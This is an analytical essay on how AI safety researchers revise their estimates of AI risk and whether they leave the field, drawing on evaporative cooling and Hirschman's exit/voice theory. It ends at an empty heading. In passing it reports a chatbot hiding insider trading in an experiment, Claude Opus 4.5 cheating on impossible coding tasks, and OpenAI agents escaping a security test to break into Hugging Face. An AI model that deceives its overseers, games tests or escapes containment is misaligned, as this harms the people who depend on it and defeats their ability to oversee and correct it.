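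Garriga-Alonso lowered his estimate of the risk because of how language models behaved. In *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* (2025), he wrote that he was "fairly convinced" of the title's claim but not certain. Companies had been using more and more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Older arguments for doom predicted that this would give models goals of their own, but he thought the models had just become better at doing what developers wanted. In an experiment by Apollo Research, a chatbot acting as a stock trader used inside information and covered it up. It almost never did this when its instructions strongly discouraged it. Garriga-Alonso concluded that the chatbot had been trying to please its managers.

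He expected critics to reply that today's models are too weak to try to take over. He argued that they are also too weak to hide a plot in their written reasoning, and that nobody had found one there. He saw no reason for later models to start plotting, especially if each generation helped to align the next.

Some readers disputed the evidence. One said that models lied to him every day, and described how ChatGPT had made up quotations from a PDF. Others thought this was ordinary error. Another reader gave a stronger example. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 cheated on impossible coding tasks 35% of the time, even when it was instructed to say that a task was impossible. In Apollo's experiment, by contrast, a clear instruction had almost eliminated the bad behaviour. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, raised a broader objection. He told Transformer that researchers are still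 working "on easy mode" because no model is really superhuman yet.

It isn't clear that Garriga-Alonso left the field. *Adrià Garriga-Alonso*, his page on the MATS fellowship's website, describes him as an independent researcher whose interests include AI welfare and scalable oversight, a central topic in alignment. His list of problems to work on next included factory farming and the welfare of digital minds, but also bioterrorism and preventing anyone from becoming a permanent dictator. He would count as a leaver in a survey of FAR.AI's staff, but a survey of everyone working to reduce severe risks might still include him. He later added a note to his post calling an aside about insider trading naive, "perhaps like the rest of the post", but he gave no new view of the risk.

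### Lower estimates without an exit

David Dalrymple, known online as davidad, stayed in his job after lowering his risk estimate. He directs a programme on safeguards for AI at ARIA, a publicly funded British research agency. Transformer reports that in January 2026 he cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment research makes no further progress.

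In 2012, as he recalls in Vals and davidad's *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*, he was unworried because he expected advanced minds to be drawn towards good values. After the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, he concluded that a machine could become brilliant at strategy without acquiring any wisdom. Language models have largely restored his earlier view, because they learn ideas about morality from human writing before anyone trains them to pursue goals.

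Dalrymple also says that talking to language models restored his confidence. In davidad and Alfour's *Dialogue*, he told his opponent, Gabriel Alfour, that this ought to make some people suspicious, including his 2024 self. Alfour replied that a chatbot's answers tend to reflect its user, and that people who can't get anything intelligible out of chatbots stop using them. If Alfour is right, people who have spent thousands of hours talking to chatbots are a self-selected group with unusually favourable experiences. Dalrymple could still be right, but his impressions would be weaker evidence for anyone else.

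His 5–8% also isn't directly comparable to survey answers about extinction or disempowerment. He told Vals that he doesn't want recognizably human systems to keep control of the far future, so he could consider a world run entirely by wise machines a good outcome, while a survey could count it as doom.

He still calls a 5–8% risk unacceptable. Around the time he lowered his estimate, he warned in an interview with *The Guardian* that there might not be time to get ahead of the risks, and said that civilization was more or less sleepwalking into the transition. Antena 3's *Omenirea e într-o cursă contracronometru cu AI* relayed the interview to Romanian readers.

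Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, lowered only part of his risk estimate. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, he puts the chance that training a model purely to predict text would produce an agent with its own aims at 1–5%, down from 5–10%. He never thought most of the risk lay there, so he had little reason to leave the field. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, a LessWrong post from 2026, describes how language models lowered its author's estimate over about five years. He still wants more safety work and says that writing the post pushed him towards more mentoring.

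Nathan Young lowered his risk estimate from about 5% to 1% in an essay on his shifting "vibes", for reasons that had more to do with society than with alignment. He thought that AI revenue was spreading across many companies, which would make it easier for governments to keep any one of them in check, and that the public was coming to dislike AI. He wrote the essay in about half an hour. He did not announce a departure, and he still considered AI a very serious issue.

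Whether someone leaves seems to depend less on the size of their risk estimate than on what they think more work would achieve. Garriga-Alonso thinks existing tools will probably be enough, so another researcher adds little. Dalrymple thinks the remaining risk is worth more effort. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has written that the risk seems "very elastic to how much people try", as Transformer reports. Someone who agrees with him could stay with an estimate of 5% for the same reason they joined with an estimate of 40%. People may also need less worry to stay in the field than to join it, because once they are in it they have the skills, colleagues and salary.

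When people do leave after changing their minds, a survey can miss the change. Suppose ten researchers all put p(doom) at 40%, and two of them fall to 5%. If the two stay, the next survey finds an average of 33%. If they quit first, it finds 40%. The accounting identity also misses the change, because its leaver term uses the 40% that the two gave before they changed their minds. This is evaporative cooling in which the doubters are former believers, and the field loses the people whose answers would have shown that evidence had changed someone's mind.

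### Mechanize's founders

Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu worked at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, before they founded Mechanize to automate work. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), they answer critics who say their company will destroy the world. They complain that the AI safety community has no standard argument or single text to respond to. They also argue that a theory can't be tested if it makes predictions only about future superintelligence and none about earlier systems.

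The rebuttal doesn't show whether the three were worried about AI risk while at Epoch, because people can argue against a conclusion they never believed. They belong beside Garriga-Alonso if their risk estimates were once high, but if the estimates were always low, they are doubters who left without changing their minds. Estimates that each of them gave while at Epoch would show which is true, and the answer may differ among the three. Some people would also say that measuring AI progress was never safety work, in which case the three didn't leave the field.

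Mechanize's advertising is weak evidence of what its founders believe about AI risk. A sponsor's notice in Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* calls alignment "perhaps the most important issue of our time" and offers software engineers at Mechanize $300,000 to $400,000 a year. The founders may not have written this job advertisement, and even if they did, someone can think that alignment is extremely important and also expect it to succeed.

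### Admitting to less worry

*You're allowed to care about things besides AI safety*, a LessWrong post, describes a conversation with a safety researcher who was fairly sure alignment would be solved by default. Whenever he told people this, they asked whether he was really more than 99% sure, and whether he shouldn't keep working for the sake of the other 1%. According to the post, nobody engaged with his news that his top priority had arguably become 100 times less important, and the social world around AI risk may make it harder for people to change their minds.

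The people who questioned him had a serious argument, since even a 1% chance of extinction means a huge number of expected deaths. But the same argument would work at 0.1%, so it is hard to see what estimate would ever justify his leaving. It also assumes that his work would make a difference in the 1% of cases where things go wrong, which it wouldn't if they go wrong for reasons he can't affect.

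Vals introduced the conversation with Dalrymple by asking for the same courage in speaking about AI optimism that LessWrong encourages in speaking about AI danger. Vals probably did not expect optimism to be welcome there.

A second-hand anecdote and a remark can't show how common the pressure is, and Garriga-Alonso's experience suggests that it has limits. He invited readers to attack his argument, they did so at length and mostly politely, and MATS still took him on as a mentor. But he already had a doctorate and a publication record. A student applying for a first grant, from a funder that looks for commitment to reducing catastrophic risk, has more to lose by mentioning that her estimate has fallen to 1%.

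### Exits without a post

Most people don't publish an essay about why they changed jobs. Someone who leaves AI safety for a bank has little to gain from a long argument with former colleagues, and she may want to return to the field. If she has become less worried about AI risk and also wants a bigger flat, she can give the flat as her reason for leaving and not mention her change of view.

Even so, people who leave quietly haven't necessarily stopped worrying. *I'm leaving AI alignment*, another LessWrong post, gives money as the reason. Its writer had nine months of funding between January 2019 and January 2020, then applied to two funds, and both turned him down. He didn't know of an alignment organization that would hire him to work remotely. In the full title, he tells others that they had better stay. Without the post, an observer could easily have counted him among the people who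 left because they had become less worried.

Public cases therefore undercount leavers, but they may also exaggerate how often a lower estimate leads to leaving. Suppose 100 people in the field lower their estimates and 10 of them leave. Leaving is more newsworthy than staying, so three of the 10 leavers write about their change of mind, but only three of the 90 who stay do. A reader who finds these six accounts misses seven leavers and concludes that half of those who become less worried leave, when only a tenth do.

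Dalrymple and Hubinger, who are among the best-known people to have lowered their risk estimates, stayed in the field. But they hold prominent posts, and reporters ask them for their estimates. A junior researcher whose estimate fell from 30% to 10% and who continued the same experiments would go unnoticed unless a survey happened to reach her twice.

### Fernando Borretti and the opposite movement

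By contrast, Fernando Borretti, a programmer and blogger, went from optimistic and excited about AI to extremely concerned. He explains the change in *The Education of a Doomer* (September 2026) but does not put a probability on the risk.

He used to think that automation would keep making people richer and that some work would always be left for humans. He now thinks that AI might do every job better and more cheaply. A state that doesn't need people's work would have little reason to support them, and they could no longer resist it by striking. He had also assumed that people would want to stay in control of AI, but over several months he watched them let chatbots write their papers and settle their arguments, and he came to expect that they would hand over control willingly. Much of his worry is about disempowerment, so a survey only about extinction might not measure how worried he has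 become.

Borretti's initial view of alignment was close to the one Garriga-Alonso ended up with. He had hoped alignment would be an ordinary engineering problem, and early language models seemed to understand human morality well. He changed his mind because of reinforcement learning, which Garriga-Alonso thought was going well. Borretti believes it has made models harder to understand and increasingly misaligned, and that incidents of serious misalignment have become more common and more consequential. He wrote almost ten months after Garriga-Alonso, so they may partly be describing different models. They disagree about whether models cheat more or less as companies apply more of this training, which researchers can measure.

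Of the people who had become calmer by January, Garriga-Alonso, Dalrymple and Young don't seem to have published new estimates since the incidents of summer 2026, so it is unclear whether they changed their minds again. Hubinger wrote in September that he personally saw a greater than 10% chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade (Financial Express, *‘AI could kill all humans’*). This may not be an increase, since his earlier figures covered only one way that things could go wrong. In the same month, Paul Christiano said that he now saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). He gave no number to compare with his 10–20% and 46% from 2023.

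Some increases in pessimism have little to do with events. *My p(doom) is 17.42%*, a post from the summer of 2026, attributes most of the increase in its writer's estimate to a new method of calculation. Other increases began before the summer. In *Have we already lost?* (2026), the writer said in April that he and others around him had become more pessimistic about the field's plans.

Few of these changes altered who belonged to the field. Borretti announced no move into safety work, and Christiano and Hubinger were already there. Jacob Tsimerman, however, announced in the summer of 2026, immediately after receiving a Fields Medal, that he was giving up mathematical research for AI safety. He has since set up an institute for mathematicians who want to help. Timothy Gowers, a fellow medallist, writes in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026) that Tsimerman was very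 worried that AI could kill everyone and also saw little future for the kind of mathematics he enjoyed. Gowers was less worried but agreed to join the institute's advisory panel. He reasoned that if mathematicians could cut the risk by even 0.1%, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation.

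## Pessimists who left technical research for advocacy or gave up

A researcher who thinks technical work can't succeed in time has a reason to stop doing it, so technical research can lose its most worried members as well as its least worried. Some of the most worried become public advocates. Suppose ten researchers put p(doom) at 30% on average and five campaigners put it at 40% on average. If two researchers at 55% become campaigners, the researchers' average falls to about 24% and the campaigners' rises to about 44%, although nobody has changed their mind.

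The campaigners' average rises only if the newcomers' average is higher. If the two researchers had been at 35%, their move would have lowered both groups' averages, to about 29% and 39%. Someone who surveyed each group separately would wrongly conclude that everyone was becoming less worried.

### Why both extremes have a reason to leave

How much good a project can do depends partly on how likely catastrophe already is. Suppose a project raises the log-odds of avoiding catastrophe by a small amount *k*. If *p* is a person's p(doom), the project lowers it by about

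$$k\,p\,(1-p)$$

With *k* at 0.1, the project removes 2.5 percentage points of risk for someone who puts the risk at 50%, about half a point for someone at 95% or 5%, and about 0.05 of a point for someone at 99.5% or 0.5%. By this measure, the very pessimistic and the very optimistic have equally little reason to stay. Even 0.05 of a point would save millions of lives in expectation, but a change that small may not be enough to keep a person motivated.

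The factor *p*(1 − *p*) is the same whether someone does research or campaigns for a treaty. A very high p(doom) is therefore a reason to leave safety work, but not in itself a reason to switch from one kind to another, which depends on which kind has the larger *k*. People with a very high p(doom) do tend to think advocacy has the larger *k*, because someone who expected alignment research to succeed would rarely put p(doom) at 95%. But a person at 20% might also think that a treaty would help more than another paper.

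### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is the clearest case of pessimists moving from research to advocacy. Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. He decided that this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to alignment. In 2017 it began a large, engineering-heavy research programme. Nate Soares, then one of its leaders, wrote in December 2020 that the programme had "largely failed", and MIRI spent the next two years looking for a better plan.

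In April 2022 Yudkowsky published a LessWrong post whose title announced that MIRI had a new "Death With Dignity" strategy. According to a reply, *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, he claimed that humanity is very likely doomed because alignment is extremely hard and nobody has a plan that could plausibly work. He also claimed that people should still try to raise the log-odds of survival, and that thinking of this as dying with dignity would help them do so.

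The title was an April Fools' joke, and MIRI had adopted no such policy, but Yudkowsky meant the pessimism. His colleagues didn't all share it to the same degree, though outsiders tend to treat MIRI as having a single opinion. In a survey about a year earlier, five MIRI researchers had put the chance of failure at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%, an average of 80%. These five may not represent the rest of the staff.

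MIRI had been pessimistic about research for years before it moved into advocacy in 2023, a change it explained in a strategy update at the start of 2024. It moved because its hope of a technical solution in time had fallen further, and because the public and policymakers had taken the danger more seriously than it expected after the release of ChatGPT. Malo Bourgon, the new chief executive, had attended a US Senate forum that opened with a request for everybody's p(doom). MIRI still thought policy work "very unlikely to save us", but it thought every other plan even less likely to. In terms of the formula, research had a small *k* for years, and MIRI switched when advocacy's *k* seemed larger.

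Yudkowsky and Soares had a further reason, given in a footnote to the update. They think humans should not attempt technical alignment at their present level of intelligence, and should first find ways to become smarter. Another footnote records a dissent by their colleague Lisa Thiergart. She thought research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term, and expected technical evidence aimed at regulators' scientific advisers and AI companies' decision-makers to achieve more than philosophical arguments aimed at the public.

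One reader thought that MIRI was giving up on research too early. Perhaps ten to twenty people had ever tried an original approach to alignment, and many of them shared the same basic assumptions. Physicists once spent decades looking for the ether, the substance they thought carried light, because they shared a wrong idea about space and time. The reader is right that a few similar failures are weak evidence that a problem can't be solved. But he suggested that a solution might take up to ten years, and the median MIRI researcher in an autumn 2023 poll expected AGI in nine, so MIRI could accept his argument and still expect a solution to come too late.

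Another reader warned that MIRI would lose credibility if alignment seemed to make progress over the next few years, whether or not the progress was real. A MIRI employee replied that the claim about alignment was true and central to MIRI's case for government action, so leaving it out would be dishonest. The warning was a good one, as Garriga-Alonso and Dalrymple have since lowered their estimates because language models behaved better than they had expected.

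Duleba (2024) wrote in *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* that MIRI's new objective was to persuade major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods. The book reached seventh place on the *New York Times* non-fiction list. That September, a reporter recalled in the *New York Times* article *A.I.'s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down* (2025) that Yudkowsky had once put the chance that AI would kill him at 99.5%.

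MIRI (2025) told donors that by December 2025 its communications team had about seven full-time staff, including both authors, and that MIRI supported only "a small amount" of technical alignment research. It budgeted about $8 million for 2026, including $3.2 million for outreach and $2.3 million for research, much of it on governance, such as how inspectors could verify what computer chips are doing. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* reports that the appeal raised about $3.4 million, which was 56% of the target but the best fundraising result in MIRI's history. Pessimists who leave technical research can therefore find paid work elsewhere in the field.

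The governance team's main product is a draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes halting dangerous advances in AI until development can proceed without catastrophic risk. In June 2026, MIRI reported in *Announcing* (2026) that, of the four governance scenarios the team had examined, only a halt did not carry an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. The same newsletter announced a new daily news service and told readers how to register for a "Stop the AI Race" march in San Francisco. By the autumn, MIRI was writing that the global conversation on AI had begun.

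MIRI's governance team still publishes research, including six papers for a 2026 workshop at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. A survey of researchers who publish at such venues might still include these people, though a survey of alignment researchers no longer would. Because the whole organization changed direction, some staff presumably changed their work for reasons that had little to do with their own estimates of the risk.

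### Mrinank Sharma

Mrinank Sharma led safeguards research at Anthropic until he resigned in February 2026. His departure made headlines because his letter to colleagues, which he also published, warned that "the world is in peril". The letter, reprinted in full in *A 'World in Peril'* (Hawley, 2026), contains no estimate of the risk from AI.

In the sentence after the warning, Sharma wrote that the peril comes "not just from AI, or bioweapons" but from many interconnected crises. He wrote that he had achieved what he wanted at Anthropic, and that he had seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, in himself, in the company and in society. He wanted to write, perhaps take a poetry degree, and do more coaching and community work. He may well have a high p(doom), but these reasons concern integrity and vocation, and he could have written the same letter with a p(doom) of 5%.

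Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning 'world is in peril'* (2026) reported that Sharma had cited concerns about bioterrorism, and that the safety team faced constant pressure to set aside what matters most. In the letter, Sharma mentions bioterrorism as something he had built defences against, and he describes the pressures as the organization's, not the safety team's in particular. Someone who read only the news report could easily take him for a pessimist who had lost hope in safety work.

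Fortune (2026) discussed Sharma's post alongside the resignation of Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning about extinction. Sharma's post reached about a million views in two days, and Coxon's reached over 100 million within days. Treating the two as the same kind of event would count Sharma as a pessimist without evidence.

If Sharma does turn to poetry, he will have left the AI safety field under any definition. A study of leavers could count his departure but couldn't show whether it raised or lowered the field's average estimate of AI risk. His colleague Dylan Scandinaro, who left Anthropic at about the same time, wrote explicitly of "extreme and even irrecoverable harm" from AI. Scandinaro became OpenAI's head of preparedness, so he is still in the field.

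### Despair and burnout

Researchers who leave out of despair think that nothing they do will matter, which usually requires a high p(doom), so their departures lower the field's average. Burnout is exhaustion, and it can also affect an overworked researcher whose p(doom) is 3%. If burnout is unrelated to p(doom), people leaving because of it will keep the average about where it was.

In a 2022 post, Yudkowsky wrote that he had worked hardest when survival seemed about 50% likely, which is where the formula gives effort the most effect. He said he had knowingly burned himself out to some degree, and now that he thought survival very unlikely, he was taking some time off and trying a little less hard. A survey that year might have recorded him as winding down, but three years later he was promoting a bestselling book, so despair doesn't always lead to a permanent exit.

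The post distressed some readers. One wrote that it had brought them to tears and asked how to cope with the idea that humanity is doomed. *Don't die with dignity* calls the framing demotivating and depressing, and expresses doubt that it would help people who think like its author to improve the odds. Both writers were still taking part in the discussion, so neither case shows that pessimistic writing drives people out of the field.

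Nobody seems to have counted the people who leave AI safety because of despair or burnout. The evidence is testimony, mostly from people who stayed. Surveys of former trainees are the obvious place to look, but fewer than half of the MATS alumni invited to its 2024 survey replied, and people who have given up on a cause have little reason to respond.

Posts that ask whether the cause is already lost have the same limitation. *Have we already lost?* defines losing as the point after which doom is both likely and outside the AI safety community's control, and concludes that this point has not been reached. Its reasons include that most people in AI don't want to die, that American voters distrust the technology, and that Anthropic had become competitive with OpenAI, which makes plans that rely on a safety-minded company leading more plausible. The post also says that practical methods for aligning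 and controlling models had kept working for longer than some people had expected.

The replies were less optimistic. One reader asked whether Anthropic's success was a reason for optimism, since its own models might begin to scheme. Another feared that AI would become a partisan issue in the 2028 and 2032 American elections, and that public hostility to AI would lead to policies that did nothing to reduce the risk of extinction. The post dates from April, before the rogue AI incidents that MIRI cites in its autumn update, which may have weakened the writer's point about control. He planned to set out a new strategy the next day, and someone who had answered yes would probably not have written the series.

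### Losing both ends

When both optimists and pessimists leave, the average risk estimate can stay the same while the remaining group becomes much more uniform. Suppose ten researchers put p(doom) at 5%, 5%, 20%, 25%, 30%, 30%, 35%, 40%, 55% and 55%. If the two at 5% and the two at 55% leave, the average stays at 30%, but the range narrows from 5–55% to 20–40%.

| Who leaves | Average of those who stay | Standard deviation |
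|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 30% | 16.6 points |
| The two at 5% | 36.3% | 12.2 points |
| The two at 55% | 23.8% | 12.2 points |
| All four | 30% | 6.5 points |

If all four leave, a survey that reports only the average shows no change. But the standard deviation falls by more than half, and everyone who remains is between 20% and 40%. The six who stay might easily believe that they converged by debating the evidence.

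The exits cancel out among researchers, but they may not across the wider AI safety field. If the two at 55% become campaigners, they still belong to the wider field, which then has eight members and an average of 36.3%, while the researchers' average stays at 30%. If they give up altogether instead, the wider field's average also stays at 30%. The effect on the field as a whole therefore depends on how many pessimists take up advocacy and how many give up, and nobody has those figures.

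The departures of pessimists and optimists are unlikely to cancel out exactly, even among researchers. In a group that averages 30%, someone at 99.5% is about 70 points above the average and someone at 1% is 29 points below, so one such pessimist leaving shifts the average about as much as two or three such optimists leaving. Timing matters too. MIRI moved away from research in 2023 and 2024, while Garriga-Alonso left his job at the end of 2025, so a survey taken between the two would have reflected only the pessimists' exit.

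## Exit, voice and loyalty in disputes over AI risk

When a worried researcher leaves an AI company, the company loses someone who might have argued against its next risky decision. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman explained how organizations lose their critics.

### Hirschman's theory

Hirschman asked what people do when an organization they belong to, or buy from, gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or try to change it, which he called voice. A parent unhappy with a state school can move her child to a private one or complain to the head teacher. Loyalty, his third term, is an attachment that makes people stay and complain even when they could easily leave.

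Hirschman's best-known claim is that easy exit weakens voice. The parents who care most about teaching tend to notice a school's decline first and would argue hardest for improvements, but they leave if they can afford private schools. The head then hears fewer complaints while the school gets worse, and local officials may even welcome the lack of complaints.

Hirschman left Germany as a young Jew after Hitler took power. He later recalled that most of the young Jews had emigrated, leaving a badly weakened community behind (quoted in Heins 2020). He thought effective protest had been impossible whether they stayed or not, but he suspected that *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* grew out of "a carefully repressed sense of guilt".

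The collapse of East Germany led Hirschman to revise his theory. For decades the government had stopped most people from leaving. In 1989 thousands escaped through neighbouring countries while crowds demonstrated in the major cities, and the two brought down the regime. Hirschman (1993) noted that exit and voice had mostly been alternatives until then, but here they worked together. People who saw their neighbours leave could tell that their discontent was common. Sociologists have since developed the idea, notably Pfaff (2006) in *Exit-Voice Dynamics and the Collapse of East Germany*.

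The political theorist Brian Barry objected in 1974 that Hirschman had merged two separate decisions, whether to leave and whether to complain. People can do both or neither. Barry also thought that loyalty was a filler term that could explain almost any outcome. His first objection matters for AI companies because some employees publish their reasons for leaving and others don't. Tom Cunningham, an economics researcher at OpenAI, accused the company in an internal message of turning his team into a propaganda arm. Landymore reports in *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter* that he then left quietly.

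Barry's distinction helps reconcile the two versions of the theory. Suppose a company has five critics. The first would object publicly on her own, the second only after one other person had, and so on up to the fifth, who would need four others to go first. If the first objects, the rest follow one by one. If she resigns silently, the other four wait for each other and nobody objects, as the 1970 theory predicts. If she publishes her reasons as she leaves, her letter counts as the first objection and the other four follow, much as in East Germany.

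### Lost critics and lost doubters

Hirschman's theory and evaporative cooling both concern how departures affect the people who remain. Evaporative cooling explains how a group's average belief changes, while Hirschman was interested in whether anyone is left to correct the organization's mistakes.

Suppose half of a company's 100 employees put p(doom) at 5% and the other half at 35%, so the average is 20%. Ten people, five from each half, regularly challenge the managers' decisions. If those ten leave, the average is still 20%, but the challenges stop. If ten quiet people at 5% leave instead, the average rises to about 21.7%, and the managers hear as many challenges as before.

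Yudkowsky expected the members who believed least to leave first, while Hirschman expected those who cared most about the organization's performance to do so. In a dispute over AI safety, many of the people who care most are probably among the most worried. If ten of the employees at 35% resign in protest, the company's average falls to about 18.3%, and it may also lose several of its critics.

### OpenAI in 2023 and 2024

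In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. About 95% of the staff signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated him, and he was back within days. The letter fits well with a formal model published in 2017 by the political scientists William Clark, Matt Golder and Sona Golder, who argued that voice has power only when people could leave and the other side needs them to stay.

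The staff who worried most about long-term risk had less success. According to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, eight people known for their concern about safety had recently left the company as of May 2024, and four of them appear not to have signed the letter. Two of the eight were reportedly fired over alleged leaks. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the Superalignment team, resigned that month. OpenAI had promised the team 20% of its computing power, but Leike said the team was struggling to get enough. He said he had disagreed with the company's leaders for some time before reaching a "breaking point", so he had tried voice before exit. OpenAI then closed the team and moved its work into other groups.

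Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the time of AGI. He risked losing nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). OpenAI backed down after the press reported on the terms.

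That August, Kokotajlo told *Fortune* that nearly half of the OpenAI staff who had once focused on long-term risks were gone. Nolan (2025), in *Another OpenAI researcher quits*, repeated the claim when Steven Adler, another safety researcher, announced that he had left after four years. The figure is a former employee's estimate and depends on whom he counted as focusing on long-term risks. Even if it is right, it describes departures from OpenAI, not from the safety field, since some of those who left went to work on safety at other companies.

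In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns. Ordinary whistleblower law protects people who report illegal conduct, and most of the risks that worried them weren't illegal. Exit had made voice easier for Kokotajlo, because he had left without promising to keep quiet. But the letter had only 13 signatures from two large companies, far fewer than the 95% of OpenAI's staff who had backed Altman.

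### The summer and autumn of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a security test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. That month more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development. The signatories exercised voice without exit, because they spoke out while keeping their jobs.

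Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). He had spent three years researching how to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought OpenAI's staff hadn't grasped what was at stake. Anthropic's staff had, he wrote, but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted no rival to be as careful.

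Coxon worked on pretraining, not safety, so his resignation did not change the safety field's average p(doom). Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text.

Two senior safety researchers at Anthropic publicly supported Coxon and kept their jobs, choosing both voice and loyalty in Hirschman's terms. Evan Hubinger agreed with Coxon and estimated a greater than 10% chance of extinction within a decade. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads its Cognitive Oversight team, said in a personal capacity that researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

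Marks also wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If that is true, one possible explanation is that senior people know more about the dangers. Another is that they joined when the companies were small and attracted mainly people who already worried about AI, in which case the pattern comes from who was hired and when.

Public attention to AI risk rose sharply after Coxon's post, and the heads of AI companies added to it by calling for a slowdown (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #81*). On 12 September Altman said that OpenAI would follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators more access. But Coxon's resignation may not have caused much of this. Coxon told *Wired* that the Hugging Face break-in had helped spur him to speak (Hall, 2026, *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*). The break-in could have led separately to the resignation,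 the replies and the companies' promises.

At the start of October OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the break-in, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR, a non-profit AI evaluator that OpenAI had let examine its records. He wrote that the company told him he was fired for the way he communicated with METR, which was part of his job (The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reprints the post). OpenAI said the decision had nothing to do with safety concerns. Its statement says that an investigation found violations of its policies on sensitive information (Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*).

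OpenAI has not published what the investigation found, so outsiders can't tell who is right. The effect on the remaining staff depends more on why they believe the three were fired than on the actual reason. In their open letter, the three wrote that OpenAI's handling of the firings had made former colleagues afraid to speak. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that they also denied being the source of a press leak about new models that are harder to monitor. They feared the company would use the firings as an excuse to drop outside evaluators. OpenAI replied that it agreed with their recommendations, and by November it had evaluators that the newsletter writer Zvi described in *AI #195* as "somewhat embedded".

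David Robinson resigned from OpenAI and explained his reasons in *The Atlantic* that October. He had helped draft the company's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, and had overseen the safety reports for 12 model launches. Financial Express quotes his view that the time for trial and error was over, and that AI companies should run like nuclear power plants or busy airports. An OpenAI spokesperson answered that the company pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. Unlike Coxon, Robinson was a safety employee, so OpenAI lost someone whose job was to find problems before a launch. He gave no probability of catastrophe, so his exit can't be included in calculations of the field's average estimate.

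### What leaving and objecting cost

Equity makes both exit and voice more expensive. An employee who resigns usually forfeits unvested shares, and one who criticizes the company may lower the value of the shares she keeps or lose her job. Anthropic went public in November 2026, so its employees' shares have a market price. About half of its employees take part in a scheme in which Anthropic matches shares they pledge to donate, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock*. Someone who plans to give her shares away may be more reluctant to forfeit them, because the charities she supports would lose the money too. Coxon had already left when he pledged in November to donate his equity.

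The law has done little to make objecting less risky. California's AI safety law protects whistleblowers, but late amendments narrowed who qualifies, according to Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025). A federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Whistleblower Protection Act, would go further by protecting current and former staff and contractors who report that a company has failed to respond to a specific danger to public safety, even if the company has broken no law. That would partly address the gap the "Right to Warn" signatories had described. Senator Chuck Grassley, who introduced the bill in May 2025, tried to rush it through the Senate in late September 2026, but it was still pending in early November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

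Even a good law might not help much if retaliation is hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch. OpenAI said the firing had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Her colleagues would have had no way to check either account.

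Some people stay because they think their replacement, or their company's replacement at the front of the race, would be worse. Hirschman argued in 1970 that the more harm an organization could do, the more its members may feel they must stay to prevent the worst. Shaya Zarkesh, who led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic and quit around the end of August 2026, thinks a similar belief has shaped the whole company. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026), he argues that if Anthropic is more likely than its rivals to do good, there is a strong altruistic case for keeping it ahead, and that this makes compromises on safety easier to justify. One example he gives is that Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development unilaterally under certain conditions.

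Employees who think the company must stay ahead may also hesitate to ask for anything that would slow it down, even if they have no intention of leaving. Zarkesh writes that few people leave Anthropic, and that he understood the extent of his own motivated reasoning only after he left. But this is the view of someone who left. People who considered the same arguments and decided that Anthropic does more good than harm mostly still work there and have had less reason to publish letters.

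### The 1970 and 1993 versions compared

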